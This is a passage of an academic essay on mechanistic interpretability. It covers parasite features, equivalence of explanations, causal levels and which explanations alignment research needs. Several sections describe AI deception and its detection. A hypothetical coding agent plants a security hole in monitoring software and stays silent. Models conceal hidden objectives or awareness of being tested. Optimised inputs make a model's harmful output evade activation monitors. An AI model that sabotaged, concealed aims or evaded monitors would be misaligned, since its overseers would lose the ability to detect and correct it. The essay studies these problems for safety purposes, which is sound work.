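A more serious difficulty is that linear maps can find false matches too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, ask us to imagine a language model in which one extra neuron records whether a sentence's subject is male or female, and nothing reads it. Let g be that neuron, with −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let n be a direction that controls the verb, so that a positive n gives "are" and a negative n gives "is". Both nouns are singular, so n = −1 in both cases. Now describe the same two activations with the coordinates

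z₁ = g, z₂ = n − 1.5g.

This map is linear and loses no information. For "man", z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 0.5. If we copy in z₁ = 1 from a sentence about a woman and keep z₂, then n = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and the model outputs "The man … are". The swap makes gender appear to control the number of the verb, although gender controls nothing in this model.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. It requires one direction that separates the inputs, another that steers the output, and groups of activations that are far enough apart. They prove that, given these, a linear map can always combine the two directions to produce a match. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can also do this.

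They then found parasites in real models. In Pythia-1b, a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates let the gender of the subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. No researcher would have believed that the model works this way, but another case is less obvious. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens, and a widely used benchmark includes the hypothesis that language models do the same. Rotations had failed to find the carried one in Llama-3.1-8B, but with the slightly more flexible map, swaps changed the tens digit as the algorithm predicts.

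Two checks suggest that this match is a parasite. Within the two coordinates, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer when the researchers moved activations along it. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the two directions lined up. Deleting both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1%. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair could have hidden part of the damage. The checks also don't rule out that the model carries a one, since it might represent the carry non-linearly.

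Parasites resemble the directions that Makelov and colleagues called illusions, but the objection to parasites is harder to answer. Wu and colleagues had argued that there is nothing inherently wrong with a direction that uses a part of the activation the output ignores. A parasite doesn't need such a part, because both of its directions may be ones the model uses all the time for unrelated purposes. A high score with a linear map is therefore better evidence than a high score with an unrestricted one, but it still needs support from a test that doesn't use the swap, such as deleting the coordinates.

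### Asking what the network represents

An explanation that mentions B₁ seems to imply that something in the network *represents* the first pair as matching. Perhaps a match should count only if the network has such representations. Geiger, Harding and Icard list three criteria, which Harding had set out earlier. For something in a system to represent a property:

1. it must carry *information* about the property;
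2. the system must *use* that information to do the task;
3. it must be possible for it to *misrepresent* the property.

The hidden units h₁ and h₂ in the hand-built network satisfy all three conditions. They are equal exactly when the first pair of inputs match, and the network's answer depends on them. If an experimenter sets both to 0 while the inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0), they represent the mismatched first pair as matching, so the network gives the wrong answer.

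The criteria also help with parasites, as long as "use" means use when the model runs normally. The extra neuron carries information about gender, but the model never uses it to choose a verb. A successful swap can't show that the model normally uses a neuron, because the swap itself may create the connection. This again suggests testing by deletion instead.

This reply is less promising, however, as a general defence against the theorem. If what a part represents depends only on its causal role, then an unrestricted translation that supplies the role also supplies the representation. A defender would need an account of what gives activations their meaning that doesn't rely only on causal role.

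Whether a network misrepresents its input depends on which algorithm we match it to. Suppose a trained network follows the three-step algorithm except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. Judged by the three-step algorithm, it misrepresents that pair. But another algorithm, with this exception written into its definition of B₁, fits the network perfectly, and by that standard the network made no mistake. To call the exception an error, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that simpler algorithms may deserve this preference because they are more useful for prediction.

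### Predicting what happens with new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard emphasize prediction most. Researchers see only a small sample of what a model does and want to know how it will behave on other inputs or after more training. If a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by using the three-step algorithm, the child should also manage shapes and arrows. An explanation that holds only for the examples used to find it doesn't help researchers make such predictions.

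This requirement excludes some contrived matches. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a non-linear translation on indirect object prompts with one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. The translation had apparently learned facts about particular names. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite a more positive result from Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate the variables that models use in tasks such as deciding whether a price falls between two numbers. Locating these variables helped them predict how the models would handle variants, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

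How much this kind of test proves depends on how new the inputs are. The same non-linear translations did well on fresh prompts that reused the training names. The parasites in Pythia and Llama also passed tests on held-out sentences and sums. I doubt that a more varied test would expose them, because a direction that separates "man" from "woman" will probably also separate "king" from "queen", and the direction that controls the verb will work with any noun. Testing on new inputs therefore guards against a translation that memorises, but not against one that joins two reliable but unrelated directions.

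### Accepting several explanations

Another response is to stop expecting a single answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* contrasts realists, who think that a network runs one particular algorithm and so need evidence that singles it out, with pragmatists, who judge explanations by how useful they are and can accept several. Realists often use simplicity to break ties, but even the smallest faithful circuits can include many that are incompatible with each other. In one of the paper's examples, a symmetry of the model swaps the two simplest explanations, so no measure of simplicity that respects the symmetry could favour either.

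Pluralism is easy to accept if the rival explanations describe the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and should continue with D. An automatic circuit search on five Pythia models produced 75 circuits. Each search used tokens from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a control set sampled according to how often each token occurs. The circuits looked specialised, and those for rare tokens were larger, but connections found only in one group's circuits also helped with the other groups. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between rare and common tokens also worked.

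The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The tests detected the difference in those models. The finding covers only connections between whole components, so the model might still treat rare tokens differently at the level of features or positions.

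Other studies found competing explanations that conflict. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), circuits found using equally defensible choices of method were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons in pretrained language models and tested every possible subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Whether several explanations are equivalent therefore has to be tested in each case.

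### When two explanations count as the same

Such a test requires a definition of equivalent explanations. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all the networks that implement an algorithm, so they estimate equivalence from samples. With their method, one can check whether two models work in the same way without first knowing how they work.

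They make a variant of each model by changing components that don't contribute to the task, which should leave its algorithm intact. Then they ask whether each model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, where "closer" means that a linear map converts one into the other with less error. Each of n rounds includes one comparison for each model. If s is the number of comparisons in which the model's own variant is at least as close, the score, which they call *congruity*, is

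1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two models work the same way, a model's own variant should win about half the time, so s is about n and the score is about 1. If a model's own variant always wins, s is 2n and the score is 0.

To test the measure on models whose algorithms were known, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Models with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the measure also reflected what the sorting algorithms have in common.

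They next compared language models on the indirect object task, for which earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the method is reliable, a researcher could study the Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the results to the one with 2.8 billion.

Good performance alone would not justify that step. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small recurrent networks trained to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All of them were 100% accurate, but the smallest group of units that carried the answer in at least about 90% of swaps had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

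Sun and Toneva's method has some of the same problems it is meant to address. They made variants of a language model by changing components outside the published circuit, so the score depends on that circuit being right, and a rival circuit would have allowed different changes. Their definition of equivalence also depends on which translations between networks and algorithms are allowed. If every translation is allowed, the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues implies that all algorithms for a task have the same implementations, so sorting a list would count as the same explanation as counting its duplicates.

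## Which explanations alignment research needs

When several explanations of a network pass the same tests, researchers can still choose between them by what they want the explanation for. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, argues that people want different things from explanations of AI systems, and that no one kind of explanation can replace the rest. Yao builds on Woodward and Craver and sorts explanations by what they help someone to change. *Diagnostic* explanations describe a model's inner workings, and *explication* makes a particular output understandable to a person. *Expectation* explanations give stable generalisations about the model's behaviour, and *role* explanations justify using the model by describing its place in a social setting.

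Yao's categories are meant to serve everyone from developers to regulators. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended, have narrower needs. Four of their tasks call for different kinds of explanation.

| Task | Question | Account that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a behaviour | What change would stop it, and what else would the change affect? | Interventionist |
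| Investigating one bad output | Why did the model do this here, rather than what it should have done? | Contrastive |
| Auditing for hidden aims | Does the model pursue something that nobody has thought to test for? | Mechanistic, once there is a lead |
| Predicting behaviour in new conditions | What will the model do in situations nobody has tried? | Mechanistic, with a generalisation that stays invariant |

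### Correcting a behaviour

An engineer can answer both questions about a correction without knowing how the model normally produces the behaviour. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing results did not predict where editing a fact in a language model worked. Researchers had often assumed that they needed to know how the model produces a fact in order to edit it, and had used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit.

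A simple sum shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's logit difference between the right and the wrong answer is y = a + b. An early layer contributes a = 3 and a later layer contributes b = 0, and in the corrupted run both are 0. Restoring a recovers the right answer and restoring b has no effect, so tracing identifies the early layer. But an engineer can change the later layer's weights so that b = −5. Then y is −2 and the model gives the wrong answer, although the early layer still stores the fact. Restoring an activation and rewriting weights are different interventions, so an interventionist has no reason to expect them to work best in the same place.

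Testing the exact change one intends to make is safer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment of this kind, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When the researchers added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced much of the drop to attention. A head's attention to an earlier position depends on how well a *key* vector from that position matches a *query* vector from the current one. In this experiment, keys that carried features for harm interacted with a refusal feature in the query, and the heads attended less to the correct answer. The researchers then *steered* the model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations. Steering against that one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

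The researchers found the feature by partly understanding the mechanism, but the 93% figure is the evidence that the correction works, and it would be just as strong if they had found the feature by luck. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites a case that relied on even less knowledge of the mechanism. Anthropic's researchers wanted to influence whether a Claude Sonnet model recognised that it was being tested. Simple steering with a direction taken from the activations on a pair of prompts was more effective than complex methods.

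A correction that works in testing can still fail under other conditions. Joshi and colleagues cite edits that revert when a user rephrases the question, and steering directions that have the wrong strength on unfamiliar inputs. The engineer therefore needs more than Woodward's minimal explanation, which covers a single change. The rule linking the edit to the behaviour has to be invariant across the prompts users will send, and the engineer has to check other behaviours for side effects.

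### Investigating one bad output

Suppose a coding agent puts a security hole into a company's monitoring software. The agent's developers need to know whether it did this deliberately or by mistake, because they would respond very differently. They can ask why the agent wrote insecure code rather than secure code, and why it kept quiet rather than reporting the flaw, since "Why did it write this code?" is too broad to settle the matter. Missing documentation might explain the first contrast but not the second. They can also vary the situation. If the agent writes the same flawed code for a program unrelated to monitoring, a mistake becomes more likely.

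Anthropic's harm experiment has this contrastive form. Its paired prompts differ by one statement, and the foil is the correct answer. But the average score does not explain the individual answers. Random guessing between two options would give 50%, so an accuracy of 48.1% does not show whether the model was withholding answers it knew. The researchers therefore tested rival explanations, including that the model had come to regard the wrong answer as factually correct.

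Explaining a single output requires a claim about what would have happened in that run if something had been different. Joshi and colleagues hold that such claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, meaning data in which the relevant factor is known to vary.

### Pearl's three levels

Joshi and colleagues base their argument on Judea Pearl's *causal hierarchy*, which sorts questions into three levels. Evidence from one level does not support claims at the next. They apply the levels to their refusal example.

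| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Do certain activations go together with refusals? | Refusal is decodable from this layer. |
| 2. Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect under the conditions tested. |
| 3. Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have caused a refusal? | That change would have caused a refusal in this run. |

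In medicine, experiments at the second level can't always settle questions at the third. Suppose half the patients who take a drug in a trial recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure the half who would have stayed ill and prevent the other half from recovering. The averages are the same either way, and doctors can't rerun each patient's case to tell the two apart. Researchers can do this with a network. If a model refuses 50 of 100 prompts both with and without a certain attention head, running every prompt both ways will show whether removing the head changed none of the answers, all 100, or some number in between.

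Joshi and colleagues say that evaluating a counterfactual takes three steps: inferring the background conditions from what happened (*abduction*), changing the variable of interest (*action*), and working out the result with the background held fixed (*prediction*). In their view, activation patching performs only the second step, because it lacks the structural model that the other two require.

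This seems wrong for a network's activations. Joshi and colleagues' layer equations are a structural model, and anyone who has the weights and the prompt has no hidden background left to infer. Rerunning the prompt with one activation overwritten completes the third step. Their coding rules classify patching used to study one specific prompt as a level 3 method, and they list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide. For the logits of a deterministic network, the two coincide whenever the original and patched runs being compared use the same prompt.

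Randomness complicates this, because language models usually choose words at random according to the probabilities they compute. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.6, and would refuse with probability 0.7 if some activation were higher. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and refuses if the number is below the probability of refusal. On one occasion the model complied, so the number was at least 0.6. The higher activation would have produced a refusal only if the number was below 0.7, and the chance of that is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. A fresh run with the higher activation would refuse 70% of the time, but that is the answer to the level 2 question. Investigators can settle the counterfactual exactly if they saved the random number. Otherwise, they can give only the 25% chance.

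Joshi and colleagues' caution is well founded when an agent misbehaves over many hours. Changing one word can alter everything the agent does afterwards, and investigators can't rerun its interactions with websites and people.

The other hard cases are counterfactuals in human terms, such as whether the agent would have acted the same way had it not believed it was being tested. To answer such a question, someone must first decide which activations amount to that belief. Joshi and colleagues point to *causal representation learning*, which studies when data suffice to recover such concepts. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can determine which of them a direction represents. This problem extends beyond level 3, because even the average effect of removing the belief over a thousand prompts is undefined until someone defines what removing it means.

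### Strong words in research papers

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how researchers word their findings, covering 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. The study assigned each claim one level for its method and another for its wording. "Is decodable from" counted as level 1, "mediates" as level 2, and "encodes", "performs" and "the circuit" as level 3. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) had wording at a higher level than the method. The wording was two levels higher in 23 of these, typically where researchers had trained a probe and wrote that the model "encodes" something. The average rate of claims worded above their method's level was 64% for papers on finding circuits and 35% for applied papers.

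The figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding, and seven language models, including Opus 4.5, repeated it. Their agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models learned from overlapping text, so they may share mistakes. The coding also treated "may encode" the same as "encodes", and the papers were not selected to be a representative sample. Leaving out 12 gaps that depended only on conventional phrases lowers the rate to 47%. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy.

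Another problem is that level 3 in this scheme combines several claims. "The circuit" suggests that there is only one, and "encodes" suggests that an activation has a certain meaning. Neither is a claim about what would have happened in a single run. Joshi and colleagues say elsewhere that uniqueness isn't a matter of levels. The pilot is better evidence that researchers use strong words than that they confuse interventions with counterfactuals.

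### Auditing for hidden aims

An auditor starts with no bad output to explain and so has no foil. If a model has a hidden aim, something in its organisation influences its behaviour across many situations, and only a mechanistic explanation could describe that fully. But the auditor first needs a way to search widely without knowing what to look for.

Marks and colleagues (2025) turned this task into an experiment by training a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asking investigators to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that translates activations into plain text. It starts with two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning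 trains both to make the rebuilt activation match the original. In an automated test, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. Anthropic also used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

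By themselves, these descriptions are evidence only at Pearl's first level, association. Training favours descriptions from which the second model can rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. In principle, a phrase could come to work as a code between the two models, with a meaning different from its ordinary one. A description such as "suspects this is a test" is therefore a hypothesis to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods, including changes to the prompt.

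Wide searches also produce false alarms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotional content, because the standard analysis they used made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Similarly, an auditor who checks 10,000 features, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, should expect about 100 false alarms in a model with no hidden aim. The paper reports that attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives. An auditor could do this by running the same search on a model known to have no hidden aim.

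Audits can also miss things. Bailey and colleagues (2024) attacked monitors that read a model's activations for signs of harmful output. They optimised inputs that made the model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless. The monitors caught almost none of these inputs, which still elicited harmful text more than 90% of the time. In one contest, the defenders retrained their monitor after every attack, and the attackers got past it more than 70 times.

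The *causal-mechanistic paradigm* is the view that one can explain an AI system by splitting it into causal parts. Its critics conclude from these attacks, together with McGrath and colleagues' findings on self-repair, that a network can produce the same behaviour in many different ways. Philosophers of mind call this *multiple realizability*, as when animals with very different brains all feel pain. If the critics are right, knowing one internal structure may not be enough to predict or control the behaviour.

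The attacks don't show that mechanistic explanation fails. A monitor only reads activations, so evading it shows that the behaviour does not need the patterns the monitor had learned. Each successful attack still worked through some causal path that a researcher could trace. The objection is much stronger against using mechanistic explanations as reassurance that a model is safe. Developers most want to rely on an audit when it finds nothing, but an auditor who finds and disables one mechanism for deception has not shown that the model has no others.

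### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires knowing how a trained system works as a whole. Developers can't test every input, and methods that explain one decision at a time don't provide a general understanding. They want researchers to study complex networks as biologists study organisms, and to aim for *holistic* explanations, which describe a trained model's whole functional organisation.

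One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not made this mistake foreseeable. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict for other labels. A similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner could be deadly.

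The case supports a weaker conclusion than the one Kästner and Crook draw. One family of neurons was enough to predict this error, even though nobody had a holistic explanation of CLIP. Wang and colleagues likewise used an incomplete circuit to predict that repeating the name "Mary" would cause errors in GPT-2 small. In both cases, researchers had a generalisation that covered untried inputs, and their knowledge of the parts gave them a reason to trust it for those inputs. Researchers can therefore use partial mechanisms to predict particular failures. But a few known mechanisms are not enough to determine whether a model has *any* dangerous response to new conditions, and Kästner and Crook are right that testing cannot fill the gap.

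Researchers choosing between two rival explanations also need to know which is more likely to hold on new inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) collects *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, from four traditions in the philosophy of science. An explanation's *accuracy* is the probability it assigns to the data it was fitted to, and its *fruitfulness* is the probability it assigns to unseen data. An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small change would improve its fit by more than it adds in complexity. *Nomological* explanations appeal to general laws. Simplicity is also a virtue, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the field has no agreed measure of it.

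*Co-explanation* measures how well an explanation connects separate observations. For two observations it is

log [P(x₁, x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E))].

Suppose CLIP makes two errors, one caused by the label "phone" and one by the label "pizza". One explanation implies that such labels either all fool CLIP or none do, with even odds. Each error then has a probability of 1/2, and so does the pair, so the co-explanation is log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit. Another explanation treats the errors as independent, each still with a probability of 1/2. The pair then has a probability of 1/4, and the co-explanation is 0.

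Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that circuit research takes good account of accuracy and falsifiability but poor account of fruitfulness, co-explanation and general laws. If they are right, circuit researchers pay least attention to the virtues that matter most for prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour *compact proofs*, in which researchers use an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over some distribution of inputs. A faithful explanation allows a shorter proof or a tighter bound. Nobody yet knows how to do this for much larger models, and the guarantee covers only the distribution in the proof, whereas safety researchers often worry about inputs outside it.

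### How complete an explanation safety work can wait for

Some leading research groups have stopped making complete explanations their main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind has stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now works on problems it considers critical to the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence. The team measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which are stand-ins for those problems. As Nanda and colleagues recommend, it starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and designs new ones only when those fail. They say this approach already looks more promising than the old one.

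Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy means little unless it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. For example, a probe for deception that does well on examples in which a model plays a liar may have learned to detect role-play instead. Joshi and colleagues cite real cases in which probes built on sparse autoencoders failed when the inputs changed.

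The risk raised in the reply is real, but it doesn't justify waiting for a complete explanation. Pragmatists can choose proxies that separate the rival explanations, for example by testing the probe on lies told outside role-play. The guarantees that Joshi and colleagues prefer also depend on assumptions about the data, and these assumptions may not hold once people use the model. How much the risk matters depends on the task. Engineers correcting a behaviour can usually measure the behaviour itself, so their proxy is close to the goal. Auditors can't check their proxy against a new model's aims in this way, because nobody knows what those aims are.

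A year later, Anthropic made a similar change. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now prioritises research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly. Another reason is the growing need to investigate why models misbehave.

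The change of priorities shows which research Anthropic's team expects to help soon. Complete mechanistic accounts may still be possible, and safety may still need one. If Kästner and Crook are right about prediction, developers are putting models into new conditions without the understanding that would let them foresee the results, and monitoring is partly a substitute for that understanding. The team hasn't given up on explanation, since it also plans to describe model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Under Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance, such descriptions can explain a model's behaviour as long as the details they leave out make no further difference to it.

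Some researchers remain more hopeful about mechanisms. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata had worked on the image classifier InceptionV1, whose last layer seemed full of neurons that each had several unrelated functions. Cammarata now attributes this to flaws in the architecture and weak research tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If this working hypothesis holds for language models in general, researchers would no longer have to train a second network to find a model's parts. They would still have to work out how those parts combine to produce, for example, an agent's false report about its own actions.
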